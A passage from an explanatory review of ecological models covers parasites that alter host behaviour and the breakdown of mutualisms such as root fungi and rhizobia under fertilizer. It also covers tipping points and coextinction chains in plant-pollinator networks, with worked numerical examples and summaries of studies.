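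The predators in the table are up to 2.3 times as dense as they would be without the parasite. *Foraging on prey that are modified by parasites* reaches a similar conclusion for individual predators, which can gain energy overall if the parasite does them little harm and makes prey easier to catch. But it denies that this makes the parasite a mutualist. Predator and parasite would qualify as mutualists if the test were whether each is denser with the other than without it. But a predator benefits from the infection of its prey, not from its own, and uninfected predators benefit too.

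Parasites that change their hosts' behavior can provide a predator with much of its food. Lafferty and Kuris describe hairworms that mature in crickets and then drive them into a Japanese stream, where the worms breed. Infected crickets were 20 times as likely as healthy ones to fall in, and they supplied 60 percent of the yearly energy intake of the Kirikuchi charr, an endangered trout-like fish.

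A predator could come to depend on the parasite. Suppose that poorer vegetation lowers the density that the prey reach on their own from 100 to 87. Predators that need 90 healthy prey cannot establish themselves there. But with f at 30, a predator population that already has the parasite can persist at about 14, and it would slowly die out if it lost the parasite.

The first predators to reach a new area get no help from the parasite, because no prey there are infected yet. Lafferty and Kuris credit this point to Fenton and Rands (2006) and apply it to Isle Royale in Lake Superior. When wolves settled there in 1949, the moose did not have the tapeworm that the two species now share. The tapeworm forms large cysts in the lungs of moose, and Lafferty and Kuris think it probably allows wolves to keep moose scarcer than they could without it. The evidence is indirect, but they suggest that ecologists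 could test the idea by comparing herds with and without the parasite, since veterinarians give wolves worming drugs before releasing them in new areas.

### When manipulation removes the hosts a parasite needs

These results change if infected predators cannot breed. With the same numbers, the equilibrium density of predators falls from 10 to 2.3 at f = 10 and to 0.8 at f = 30, while that of prey rises to about 98 and 99 respectively. Manipulation then removes most of the hosts in which the parasite reproduces.

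Fenton and Rands assumed that infected predators were infertile and found that manipulation made predator and prey numbers oscillate more. Rogawa, Ogata and Mougi (2018), in *Parasite transmission between trophic levels stabilizes predator–prey interaction*, found the opposite in a model where infected predators could breed. The parasite alone could cause cycles, and strong manipulation damped them. When they made infected predators infertile, manipulation destabilized the populations in their model too.

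Rogawa and colleagues explain that predators normally multiply when prey are abundant and so bring the prey back down. If eating infected prey sterilizes predators, this response comes late and the populations overshoot. Manipulation had a stabilizing effect even when infected predators bred at a very low rate. The researchers knew of no parasite of this kind that castrates its final host, which favors their assumption, but they called for systematic comparisons of fertility.

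Population cycles are more likely to cause extinction when populations are small. *Parasite-mediated predation determines infection in a complex predator–prey–parasite system* (Hijar Islas, Milne and colleagues, 2024) models a parasite that stops infected predators from breeding but does not make prey easier to catch. In the equations, predators repeatedly become very scarce and then recover. In simulations of separate individuals, the predators can die out by chance while scarce. The parasite then dies out too, and the prey recover.

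A disease can have such effects without passing from prey to predator. *Infectious Disease Induces Emergent Oscillations, Extinction and Changes in Community Persistence* (2026) models a three-level food chain in which infection changes how well animals hunt and how easily predators catch them. Infection of the middle species caused lasting oscillations, and infection of the top predator could drive it extinct.

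Manipulation can also make infected prey easier to catch for a predator that cannot host the parasite. If this unsuitable predator catches infected prey as easily as the suitable one does, and the two are equally numerous, the parasite's chance of reaching the suitable predator cannot exceed one half for any value of f. The unsuitable predator may also displace the suitable one. In the model of Long and colleagues, the parasite disappeared whenever the unsuitable predator was better at catching both healthy and infected prey.

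### Steering insect carriers

A parasite spread by insects would gain from changing which hosts the insects bite. If 1 percent of hosts are infected and insects bite them three times as readily as healthy hosts, the share of bites that land on infected hosts rises from 1 to 2.9 percent, so insects pick up the parasite almost three times as often.

When half of the hosts are infected, insects' preference for them raises their share of bites from 50 to 75 percent, so more insects pick up the parasite. But insects that carry the parasite then deliver only 25 percent of their bites to healthy hosts instead of 50. The product of the two shares, which determines transmission, falls by a quarter. Transmission is fastest if insects prefer infected hosts before they pick up the parasite and healthy hosts afterward.

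### Adaptation or side effect

Sick animals often behave oddly, and predators often catch them more easily. A change in behavior may therefore be a by-product of illness, or a defense by the host, and still help the parasite spread. In the models above, f has the same effect whatever causes the change. The cause matters for evolution, however, because natural selection acting on the parasite would maintain an adaptation but not a side effect that gives the parasite no advantage.

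The parasitologist Robert Poulin proposed that the change in a host's behavior should increase its risk from predators that can host the parasite. *How cunning is the puppet-master?* describes cases that fit, in which infected snails and amphipods (small crustaceans) behave in ways that should expose them to birds, which can host the parasite, but not to fish, which cannot. However, the same study found that sticklebacks with a bird tapeworm appeared fearless in general.

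A parasite's effect on its host's behavior may not have to be precise to be adaptive. *Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite Enhances Their Predation* reports that amphipods infected with this bird parasite changed their behavior in unspecific ways, and that birds still ate more of them. Selection could favor such a change if the parasite gains more from being eaten by suitable hosts than it loses from being eaten by other predators.

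A larva dies if a bird eats it too early, so a parasite that has evolved to change its host's behavior should leave that behavior alone, or make the host more cautious, until it can infect the predator. In *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites reveals the mechanism*, sticklebacks took more risks once their tapeworms could infect a bird. But fish with immature tapeworms were never more cautious than uninfected fish, and some were bolder. These results fit a by-product of illness at least as well as an adaptation.

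In reviews of many studies, infection usually changes behavior and raises predation, but by less than the killifish case suggests. Lafferty and Kuris cite a review of eight studies in which parasites multiplied predation on their hosts by 1.62 to 7.5. Poulin's 1994 meta-analysis found moderate changes in behavior, and a 2023 meta-analysis by Hasik and colleagues found that infection typically increased predation. Neither meta-analysis distinguishes parasite adaptations from side effects of illness. Weinersmith and colleagues note that only 10 percent of recent studies of worms that spread when their hosts are eaten infected the hosts experimentally. In the rest, unusual behavior may have led to the infection.

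The same problem affects research on *Toxoplasma* in larger animals. *Fallow deer approaching humans are more likely to be seropositive*, from August 2025, found antibodies to the parasite more often in deer that approach people. This could be because infection makes deer bold or because bold deer encounter more parasites.

About a quarter of people worldwide have antibodies to Toxoplasma gondii. Many researchers have looked for effects on personality and risk-taking, but the results are weaker than in rodents. One experiment with women found no significant link between infection and financial risk-taking. A 2026 study of young adults did report associations with behavior, but comparing people with and without antibodies, even when they are matched, cannot establish whether the infection or the behavior came first. The parasite rarely reaches cats through people, so any real effect on human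 behavior would probably be a by-product of changes that help the parasite in other hosts.

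## What happens when a partner's service can be had elsewhere

In the models of mutualism so far, a population could get its partner's service only from that partner. Real populations often have another source. Soil may already contain the phosphorus that a root fungus would deliver, and a farmer can spread the nitrogen that bacteria would otherwise provide.

### When a partner is no longer worth its cost

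Let x be the amount of the service that comes from an outside source, measured in the same units as partner density. The saturating benefit becomes

β(M + x)/(h + M + x)

Without the partner, the population would still receive βx/(h + x). The partner's own contribution is the difference, which simplifies to

βhM/((h + x)(h + M + x))

If maintaining the partnership reduces each individual's growth by c, for instance because it has to feed the partner, the partnership becomes a net disadvantage when the partner's contribution to growth falls below c. The table uses the illustrative values β = 5, h = 1, M = 3 and c = 0.5, which do not describe any real species.

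| Outside supply (x) | Benefit without the partner | Benefit with the partner | Partner's contribution | Contribution minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 | +3.25 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 1.50 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 4.29 | 0.54 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 4.17 | 4.44 | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| 10 | 4.55 | 4.64 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

The partner is just as abundant in the last row as in the first, but its contribution shrinks because the outside source already provides most of the benefit the population can use. Once x exceeds about 3.2, individuals that stop supporting the partner grow faster than those that continue, so natural selection favors ending the exchange. Above 9, no number of partners could make up for what the population gives them, because even an unlimited number could add only βh/(h + x). The population that gives up its partner is better off than it was with no outside source. The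 partner loses what it received from the population, and if it is obligate it dies out unless it finds another host.

A population may be able to live alone long before this point. One with an intrinsic growth rate of −1 becomes facultative at an outside supply of only 0.25, but its partner remains worth keeping until x reaches 3.2.

Many organisms can also gradually reduce what they give their partners. Suppose that each unit of partner density lowers growth by 1/6, so that three units still lower it by 0.5. Growth is then highest when M + x is about 4.5. The population does best with about 4.5 units of partner when there is no outside source, and with about 1.5 when the outside supply is 3. Each unit supplied from outside lowers the best partner density by one unit, until it reaches zero at an outside supply of about 4.5.

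The partner is more valuable when the other source is unreliable. If x is usually 10 but sometimes drops to zero, the partner contributes 0.10 most of the time and 3.75 during the failures. Its average contribution exceeds the loss from keeping it if the source fails more than about 11 percent of the time. The failures must also come soon enough, because individuals without the partner can go from 1 to 99 percent of the population in about 23 units of time while the source works. If the first failure comes later than that, few individuals still have the partner.

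These calculations treat the outside source as a perfect substitute for the partner. But a root fungus that supplies phosphorus may also protect its plant against disease and drought, which phosphorus in the soil would not do.

### Partners as traders

Biological market theory, which Noë and Hammerstein developed in the 1990s, treats partners as traders who can choose whom they exchange goods with. *Mutualistic stability in the arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis* (Kiers and van der Heijden, 2006) applies the theory to arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, the most widespread group of root fungi. In such a model, the gains from trade depend on how easily each partner can obtain each resource alone and how much of each it needs.

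The fungi consume between 5 and 20 percent of the carbon that a plant fixes. On poor soil the plant may lose little by this, because a plant short of nutrients accumulates sugar that it cannot use for growth. On rich soil the plant can use that sugar to grow. Fertile soil therefore reduces what the fungus contributes and increases what the plant gives up to feed it, so the table, which keeps the cost fixed, understates the effect of fertile soil. The argument is partly hypothetical, but Kiers and van der Heijden note that the clearest evidence of fungi harming plants comes from conditions with plentiful nutrients or little light.

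Each side also has alternative partners within the mutualism. A plant's roots typically carry 3 to 10 types of fungus, and one fungus can connect to several plants. A plant may be able to favor the fungi that supply it best, but a fungus that one plant cuts off can keep feeding from another. *Free to choose*, a study of human cooperation, predicts that people will leave a partnership when investing further in it would bring them less than they could gain on average elsewhere.

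### Plants that gave up their root fungi

Plants and arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi have been partners for more than 350 million years. Some plants get up to 90 percent of their phosphorus from the fungi, according to Werner and West in *Plant relationships breakdown when they meet new ‘fungi’*. Yet 10 to 20 percent of plant species have no such fungi.

To find out how this happened, Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues compiled records for 3,736 seed plant species in *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* (2018). They placed the species on an evolutionary tree and used statistical models to infer which ancestors had the fungi. The models allowed some lineages to gain and lose the fungi faster than others. In the best-fitting model, about 2,600 of the species belonged to lineages that strongly tend to keep the fungi, about 830 to lineages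 that gain and lose them easily, and about 290 to lineages that tend to stay without them.

The common ancestor of seed plants almost certainly had the fungi. Since then, plants have given them up completely and survived about 25 times. (The median over 100 versions of the tree was 25.4, with a standard deviation of 7.7.)

Werner and colleagues then recorded which species had a substitute. In their data, 820 species had another symbiont that supplies nutrients, either a different kind of root fungus or bacteria that fix nitrogen. Another 109 had a different way of getting nutrients:

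- **Carnivory:** the plant traps and digests insects.
- **Parasitism:** it takes nutrients from other plants or from fungi.
- **Cluster roots:** it grows dense clumps of fine rootlets, which can extract phosphorus from very poor soil.

A model in which the fungi and the substitutes evolve together fitted the data far better than one in which they evolve independently. In most losses of the fungi, the plant switched to another partner. Some plants acquired the substitute before losing the fungi, and others acquired it afterwards.

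Some plants, including members of the cabbage order, have neither the fungi nor a known substitute. All such lineages arose within the last 30 million years, whereas pines switched to a different kind of fungus more than 200 million years ago. Among plants without a substitute, the estimated rate of regaining the fungi was about ten times the rate of losing them.

Having both the fungi and a substitute was also less stable than having just one. Werner and colleagues suggest that two root symbionts often provide benefits too similar to justify the resources needed to keep both, as in the lower rows of the table. Their conclusions still held in simulations with errors in a quarter of the records.

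A study of living species can show which ways of living without the fungi have lasted, but it cannot count the lineages that gave up the fungi, found no substitute and died out. Suppose that lineages with neither the fungi nor a substitute lasted 10 million years on average before dying out or regaining the fungi. If the rate at which they did so was constant, only about 5 percent would last 30 million years in that condition. The lack of old cases therefore suggests that the condition is short-lived, but it does not show how often it ended in extinction rather than in regaining the fungi.

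The pattern also does not prove that substitutes caused the losses. A move to colder or poorer ground could have both favored a new partner and made the old one less useful. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that some plants may have switched because their fungi had become parasites. Some plants with no known substitute may have an undiscovered one, since researchers recently found a member of the cabbage family that gets phosphate from an unrelated group of fungi.

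A mutualism can also end because the partner is scarce. In the example above, the partnership does more harm than good when the partner's density is below about 0.11, even if there is no outside source. *Partner abundance controls mutualism stability* (Chomicki and Renner, 2017) reports 12 losses of the partnership in plants that house ants. The losses occurred at high altitudes, where ants are scarce, and apparently only in plants that had not specialized on particular ants.

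### Adding the nutrients that partners exchange

Experimenters can supply a partner's service directly. In the yeast experiment of Hoek and colleagues, one strain needed tryptophan and the other needed leucine. Their model multiplies a strain's growth by (Y + a)/(Y + a + κ), where Y is its partner's density, a is the added amino acid and κ is a constant. This is the same formula as above, with a as the outside source. Hoek and colleagues varied the supply from 0 to 200 micromoles of tryptophan per liter, always with eight times as much leucine.

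| Tryptophan and leucine added (micromoles per liter) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Both strains die out |
| 1 and 8 | The strains survive only together |
| 8 and 64 | Each can live alone but is denser with the other |
| 32 and 256 | The strain that needs tryptophan is sparser than it would be alone, and the other is hardly affected |
| 200 and 1,600 | The strain that needs tryptophan begins to displace the other |

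The first two rows show that a little outside supply can keep a mutualism going, and the same is true in the equations for obligate partners. With β at 3.9, both populations died out from any starting density. An outside supply of 0.1 to each would let them persist together, although neither could survive on that supply without its partner.

The strains were genetically engineered to overproduce an amino acid, so they could not stop contributing to the partnership. The experiment therefore shows how an outside source changes a partner's value, but not whether evolution would end the exchange.

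In simulations, Hoek and colleagues added a slower-growing strain that made both amino acids and a faster-growing one that made neither. The self-sufficient strain took over when the supply of amino acids was low, and the strain that made neither took over when it was high. At intermediate supply, the original pair resisted both added strains.

*Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, from 2025, describes a more recent experiment in which bacteria did become self-sufficient. They had needed each other's amino acids, and they survived stress by evolving to live without the exchange. The proposed explanation is that needing a partner can limit how well each species adapts to the stress. If so, a mutualism can end when conditions are harsh as well as when resources are plentiful.

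Nitrogen fertilizer provides a field test. Bacteria called rhizobia live in nodules, which are lumps on the roots of legumes such as clover. The plant feeds the bacteria carbon, and they convert nitrogen from the air into a form it can use. Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, took soil from six pairs of plots in Michigan. One plot in each pair had received nitrogen fertilizer for 33 years. The researchers added small amounts of the soil to pots of clover seedlings and gave the plants no nitrogen, so they had to rely on bacteria for it.

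After eight weeks, the plants that had received soil from the fertilized plots weighed 55 percent less above ground than the others. Two changes in the bacteria may explain this. Among related bacteria, the share made up by the clover's main partner was about a third as large in the fertilized soil. In the nodules, a set of symbiosis genes associated with poor service was more than 28 times as common. Bacteria carry these genes on a plasmid, a piece of DNA that they can pass to one another.

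Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost growth to each change. This division is uncertain because the estimated effect of the poor-service genes fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.069), and the study did not detect a difference between the two effects, which does not show that they are equal.

The experiment suggests what clover would face if the fertilizer stopped. After decades of fertilization, its bacterial partners were less able to replace the fertilizer. No one knows how long the bacteria would need to recover or why they declined. Fertilized plants may have done less to punish poor partners, or other bacteria may have outcompeted the good ones.

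Shantz, Lemoine and Burkepile (2016), in *Nutrient loading alters the performance of key nutrient exchange mutualisms*, combined many studies of added nutrients on land and in the sea. Almost everywhere, the partner that photosynthesizes benefited at the expense of the one it feeds. Plants gained at the expense of root fungi, for example, and algae at the expense of the corals they live in. One would expect this if partners give less in exchange for nutrients that they can get elsewhere.

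### How organisms lose the ability to supply themselves

By the same arithmetic, an organism can also become more dependent on its partner. Suppose an organism makes 3 units of a nutrient for itself and a partner reliably supplies another 10. The partner is now the outside source that makes the organism's own production less valuable. Those 3 units add only 0.10 to growth, so if making them reduces growth by 0.5, a mutant that has lost the ability grows faster. As such mutants spread, a facultative population can become obligate.

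An organism that loses a partner may be able to acquire it again, but it seldom recovers a lost gene. Abandoning a partner can therefore become permanent if the organism also loses the genes needed to form the association. Werner and colleagues think this loss was probably an important step for plants that gave up their root fungi.

Aphids and *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside their cells, can no longer live without each other for long. Aphids pass the bacterium to their offspring, and it makes amino acids that their diet of plant sap lacks. Its genome is about 640,000 base pairs long, roughly a seventh as long as that of its relative *Escherichia coli*. It has kept most of the genes for making the amino acids that the aphid needs but has lost many of the genes for making compounds that the aphid supplies.

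Some of these losses may have spread by chance rather than because natural selection favored them. Only a few bacteria pass from each aphid to its offspring, and in such small populations even harmful deletions can spread this way. *Buchnera* therefore shows how dependent a symbiont can become, but it is weaker evidence that symbionts lose genes because doing so saves resources.

In 2012 Morris, Lenski and Zinser proposed that selection does favor such losses in free-living microbes. They called this the Black Queen hypothesis, after the queen of spades, a card that players of Hearts try to avoid holding. One of their examples was *Prochlorococcus*, an ocean bacterium that has no gene for catalase, an enzyme that breaks down toxic hydrogen peroxide. It survives because other microbes remove enough of the peroxide from the water around them. This also protects nearby cells that don't make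 the enzyme, so any cell that stops making it saves the resources needed to make it and is still protected.

This process limits itself if only microbes supply the service. As more of them lose the ability, the supply falls and the ability becomes valuable again to those that still have it. Some microbes should therefore keep it, while the rest come to depend on them.

Some plants have lost the ability to photosynthesize. *Specificity of assemblage, not fungal partner species, explains mycorrhizal partnerships* reports that plants that take carbon from fungi have evolved more than 40 times. About 580 species appear to get all their carbon this way, and most have no chlorophyll. Others, such as *Burmannia coelestis*, still photosynthesize but take extra carbon from fungi. The plants without chlorophyll depend completely on fungi, but they generally act as parasites and give the fungi nothing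 in return.

### The dispute over how fragile mutualism is

Biologists disagree about how easily mutualisms break down. In *Pathways to mutualism breakdown* (2006), Sachs and Simms described three routes, in which a mutualist goes extinct, becomes a parasite or returns to living on its own. They searched evolutionary trees for cases and concluded that shifts to parasitism were relatively rare, but that many kinds of organisms had returned to independence. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) added switches to new partners and argued that breakdown could worsen the effects of environmental change.

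Frederickson replied to the wider belief that mutualisms are precarious in a 2017 article, *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown*. That belief rests largely on the idea that selection favors cheaters. Much of the evidence concerns rhizobia:

- **For cheating:** Porter and Simms, in *Selection for cheating across disparate environments in the legume‐rhizobium mutualism*, found that selection favored cheating by the bacteria but not by the legumes. Gano-Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Interspecific conflict and the evolution of ineffective rhizobia*, found strains that gave their hosts almost nothing and multiplied better inside them. Strains that helped more also tended to be less common locally.
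- **Against it:** Frederickson (2020), in *No selection for cheating in a natural meta‐population of rhizobia*, disputed the conclusion of Gano-Cohen and colleagues. *Scent of a Symbiont* cites a meta-analysis in which the interests of host and bacterium were widely aligned. Many mutations that harmed the host also made the bacteria less competitive, and mutations that helped the bacteria at the host's expense were rare.

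The two sides partly differ over what counts as cheating. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) counts a partner as a cheater only if it gains fitness by giving less. By that standard, it found many poor partners but very little evidence that any were cheaters. The bacteria in Michigan have not been shown to meet the standard either. The genes for poor service became more common in fertilized soil, but Bedwell and colleagues did not show that the bacteria spread because they gave clover less.

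Hosts can also punish poor partners. Legumes can cut off oxygen to nodules that supply too little nitrogen, and fig trees drop figs that their wasps have not pollinated (Veresoglou, Halley and Lambers, 2025, *Seedling mortality in arbuscular mycorrhizal systems*). Punishment is harder when a host carries a mixture of symbionts, as plants do with root fungi.

*Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, also from 2025, found that a legume shut down symbiotic functions and activated its defenses when its bacteria fixed no nitrogen. This control matters because the bacteria can divide within hours, while a plant generation takes months or years, so cheaters are much more likely to arise among the bacteria than among the plants.

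Some mutualisms may not need punishment. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, the simulated plants and fungi could not choose their partners, yet stable mutualism evolved in 66 percent of the 231 combinations of nutrient uptake tested. However, the model assumes that partners trade resources one for one, which limits how much either can take without giving.

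By contrast, *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs* (2026) reports that *E. coli* that had evolved in the laboratory to live in stinkbugs outcompeted the insects' natural symbiont, although it helped them reproduce much less. This shows that a worse partner can displace a better one within a host, but not that it would spread through wild stinkbugs, since hosts that carry it leave fewer offspring.

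The evidence on cheating favors Frederickson's view that most mutualisms are not close to collapse. The record of root fungi also supports it, since seed plants have completely lost these partners only about 25 times in more than 350 million years. But resistance to cheaters does not protect a mutualism when a partner's service is easy to get elsewhere. In Michigan, 33 years of fertilizer left clover with much less effective bacterial partners, although the plants and bacteria still formed nodules together.

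## Tipping points and chains of extinction in networks of mutualists

A plant with several pollinators can often survive the loss of one because the others still pollinate it. But those pollinators may need plants that the lost pollinator kept abundant, so the damage can spread to species that never interacted with the lost pollinator. Some models of this process track the density of every species. In others, researchers ignore density, delete species one at a time, and count how many of the remaining species have lost the partners they need.

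### The saturating model with many species

Let Nᵢ be the density of plant i and Mₖ the density of pollinator k. The saturating model becomes

(1/Nᵢ) dNᵢ/dt = rᵢ + βSᵢ/(h + Sᵢ) − Σⱼ sᵢⱼNⱼ, where Sᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖMₖ

The weight wᵢₖ measures how much each unit of pollinator k helps plant i, and is zero if k does not visit i. The sum Sᵢ replaces the single partner's density. Self-limitation is now sᵢᵢ, and the other sᵢⱼ measure competition from other plants. Each pollinator has an equation of the same form, with plants as its partners.

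The benefits from different partners add up before they saturate, so partners can partly replace one another. With β = 5, h = 1 and weights of 1, a plant's benefit falls only from 3.33 to 2.5 when it loses one of two pollinators, each at density 1.

Modelers find a network's tipping point by gradually making conditions worse for its species. Some reduce the weights, which lowers the benefit from each partner. Others subtract an amount D from the per-capita growth rate of every pollinator species, which could represent the effect of a pesticide or a disease.

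### Why pollinators that share a plant collapse together

Consider a plant that can live alone at a density of 0.25, and several pollinators that feed only on it and do not compete with each other:

(1/N) dN/dt = 0.25 + 5S/(1 + S) − N

(1/M) dM/dt = −D + 5N/(1 + N) − M

S is the total density of pollinators, and the second equation applies to each of them.

| Pollinators sharing the plant | Stress (D) at which they collapse | Stress below which they can return |
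|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.71 | 1.00 |

With more pollinator species, the plant stays denser, and each species can survive stress that would kill it if it were the only pollinator. At D = 3, for example, two pollinator species persist, but if a disease removed one, the other would die out as well, although neither affects the other directly. Once all the pollinators are gone, the plant's density falls back to 0.25. The first few pollinators to return have the same small food supply regardless of how many species there were before, so the hysteresis seen in pairs of species increases as more species share the plant.

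*The Resilience of Plant–Pollinator Networks* (Bascompte and Scheffer, 2023) describes a similar pattern that Lever and colleagues (2014) found in simulated communities, most of which had 25 plants and 25 pollinators. In a nested network, specialists (species with few partners) mostly interact with partners that generalists also use. Lever and colleagues first linked plants and pollinators at random, then made the networks more nested by repeatedly moving a link to a species that already had more links. They assumed that a species with four partners gains half as much from each partner as a species with one partner does, so its total gain before saturation is twice as large.

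All the species were facultative at first, with intrinsic growth rates between 0.05 and 0.35. Each pollinator became obligate once D exceeded its growth rate. Lever and colleagues raised D in steps of 0.01, letting the densities settle after each step, until no pollinators were left. They then lowered D, allowing a little immigration so that lost species could return.

Random networks with few links typically collapsed in several stages, losing a few species each time. Nested networks withstood more stress but then usually lost all their pollinators at once. Pollinators that share plants compete, but they also help each other by keeping those plants abundant, and this help becomes more important as stress increases. The main exceptions were nested networks in which many specialists relied on a single generalist, because that group could collapse separately from the rest.

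Nested networks began to recover at higher stress (D) than random networks did, so they were not harder to restore. After a nested network collapsed, D had to fall further before the first pollinators returned, because the network had withstood much more stress before collapsing. The disadvantage of nested networks is that so many pollinators disappear at once. Lever and colleagues drew growth rates and benefits at random instead of measuring them, and Bascompte and Scheffer consider it unknown how general the result is.

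### Reducing a network to two equations

A model of a 50-species network needs 50 equations, with many parameters that nobody has measured. *Predicting tipping points in mutualistic networks through dimension reduction* (Jiang and colleagues, 2018) tests whether two equations are enough, one for the average density of the plants and one for that of the pollinators. These equations are the two-species saturating model with a small immigration term. *Network-based restoration strategies maximize ecosystem recovery* gives them in full.

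Jiang and colleagues took the links between species from 59 real networks and simulated the densities. They stressed each network by removing a growing share of the pollinators and by raising the pollinators' death rate. *Predicting tipping points in complex environmental systems*, a commentary by Moore (2018), reports that the two equations predicted the tipping point in every network that had one, and had no tipping point where the full simulation had none. Raising the death rate produced hysteresis, while removing pollinators from networks with low intrinsic growth rates produced a tipping point without hysteresis.

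The accuracy depended on how Jiang and colleagues averaged the benefits. A simple average gives every species the same weight, which would work if the links were random enough, but in real networks they are not. One alternative is to weight species by their number of links. If three pollinators visit one, two and four plants and receive total benefits of 1, 1.41 and 2, the simple average is 1.47. The weighted average is 1.69 because the pollinator with four plants counts four times as much as the one with a single plant.

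The two equations were tested only against a larger simulation with the same assumptions. Their success means that most of the detail in the larger simulation has little effect on where its tipping point lies, but it is not evidence that real communities have tipping points.

*Generalized dimension reduction approach for heterogeneous networked systems with time-delay* (2023) found that reducing the network to a single equation was inaccurate near the tipping point when some species had many more links than others. Five equations came very close to a full simulation of 100 species. An average across species also cannot identify which will disappear first, so *Extinction Chains Reveal Intermediate Phases Between the Safety and Collapse* develops a reduction that predicts a tipping point for each species and the order in which they disappear.

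### Deleting species one at a time

Coextinction models need only a list of which species interact. In *Tolerance of pollination networks*, Memmott, Waser and Price (2004) used records of flower visits that other biologists published in the 1920s. Their network from Pikes Peak in Colorado has 97 plants, 275 pollinators and 918 interacting pairs, so the average plant has more than nine pollinators. A second network, from Illinois, has 456 plants. Memmott and her colleagues deleted pollinators one after another and counted a plant as lost once it had no pollinators left.

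A small nested network shows why the order of deletion matters. Pollinator A visits plants 1, 2 and 3, pollinator B visits plants 1 and 2, and pollinator C visits only plant 1. The table compares deleting the specialist first with deleting the generalist first, under two rules for when a species dies out. Under the stricter rule, plant losses can also cause pollinators to die out.

| A species dies out when it has lost | Order of removal | Plants left after one, two and three removals |
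|---|---|---|
| all its partners | C, B, A | 3, 3, 0 |
| all its partners | A, B, C | 2, 1, 0 |
| at least half its partners | C, B, A | 3, 0, 0 |
| at least half its partners | A, B, C | 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, deleting A destroys the whole network. Plant 3 loses its only pollinator and plant 2 loses half of its pollinators, so both die out. B has then lost one of its two plants and dies out too. That leaves plant 1 with one pollinator out of three, so it dies out, and C dies out because plant 1 was its only plant.

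Memmott and colleagues used the lenient rule, under which a plant goes extinct only after losing all its pollinators. Plants disappeared fastest when the best-connected pollinators were removed first, but even then the share of plants lost did not exceed the share of pollinators removed. Most plants had several pollinators, and specialist plants usually had at least one generalist pollinator. When the least-connected pollinators were removed first, these generalists survived until late in the sequence.

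Bane, Pocock and James (2018) examined how much such results depend on the rules in *Effects of model choice, network structure, and interaction strengths*. They deleted plants from six networks and counted the surviving pollinators, mostly assuming that a species dies out after losing half its links. They acknowledge that any such cutoff is arbitrary.

Bane and colleagues compared a simple model, in which extinctions do not spread, with two models in which they do. In one, extinctions passed back and forth between plants and pollinators, as in the example. In the other, they spread between plants that shared pollinators, as a plant disease might. The two kinds of spread had opposite effects on the estimated robustness of every network, and including how often each pollinator visited each plant tended to amplify the difference. A robustness score from one such model is therefore weak evidence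 about how a real community would fare.

Other models replace the cutoff with a probability. In *Plant-Pollinator Coextinctions and the Loss of Plant Functional and Phylogenetic Diversity*, the chance that species i dies out after losing partner j is

Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢdᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the share of species i's interactions that are with species j, and Rᵢ is how much i depends on those interactions. A plant that can fertilize its own flowers has a low R. Suppose R is 0.6 for all three plants in the example and each plant's pollinators visit it equally often. Deleting A then eliminates plant 3 with a probability of 0.6, plant 2 with 0.3 and plant 1 with 0.2. Plant 3 may therefore survive without pollinators, and plant 1 may die out even though it still has two. If plant 1 dies out, C loses its only source of food, so a single deletion can start a long chain of extinctions.

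This approach can misjudge rare species. Observers see few of their interactions, so they may record a plant with five pollinators as having one.

The likely order of losses is also uncertain. *Plant survival and keystone pollinator species in stochastic coextinction models* simulates 10,000 sequences for each of three orders: random, generalists first and specialists first. Farming and habitat breakup have harmed specialist pollinators more than generalists, so specialists first, the least damaging order in the table, is the most realistic one for those threats. The generalists-first order could apply if managers remove an invasive pollinator that has become the main visitor to many native plants.

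All these models count a pollinator fully until it is deleted, even if only a handful of individuals remain. They therefore cannot represent the kind of collapse that Lever and colleagues simulated, in which every species is still present just before the tipping point.

### Few collapses in the field

The number of coextinctions forecast can be large. Bascompte and Scheffer describe one such forecast for seven European pollination networks, which removes the plants that climate models predict will disappear by 2050 and by 2080 and then tracks the resulting coextinctions. A plant's location best predicted whether climate alone would eliminate it, but once coextinctions were included, its survival depended most on which network it belonged to.

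Biologists have documented few coextinctions, however, and have even less evidence of sudden collapse. Terpstra, Marquitti and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Adaptive foraging of pollinators fosters gradual tipping under resource competition*, report no direct evidence of a tipping point in any pollinator community. Their only pollination example is a single bee colony. Latty and Dakos (2019), in *The risk of threshold responses, tipping points, and cascading failures*, note that colonies, populations and communities can each respond to stress either smoothly or abruptly, so a colony's collapse does not show that a community would collapse in the same way.

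One explanation is that the models exaggerate dependence. Vanbergen and colleagues (2017) note that many plants with insect pollinators can still fertilize themselves. The species that depend most on mutualists may also have the most partners, as tends to be the case among plants and the animals that disperse their seeds. The species most likely to lose all their partners would then be the ones that need them least. In simulations that include this pattern, far fewer species die out, and nestedness has little effect.

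Coextinctions may also happen slowly or go unnoticed. A long-lived plant can live for decades without producing seedlings, and an insect that lives on one rare plant may vanish before anyone has described it. The scarcity of recorded cases is therefore better evidence against rapid, widespread collapse than against a gradual loss of dependent species.

### Pollinators that switch plants

Real pollinators can also switch to other flowers when their usual ones become scarce. Bane and colleagues credit Kaiser-Bunbury and colleagues with adding this switching, based on observed behavior, to coextinction models. Networks in which pollinators could switch tolerated more deletions than networks with fixed interactions.

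Terpstra and colleagues extended the density model of Lever and colleagues by letting pollinators switch between plants. Each pollinator divides a fixed amount of foraging among the plants it can use and gradually shifts toward those that offer the most food relative to demand. The simulated communities had 15 plants and 35 pollinators.

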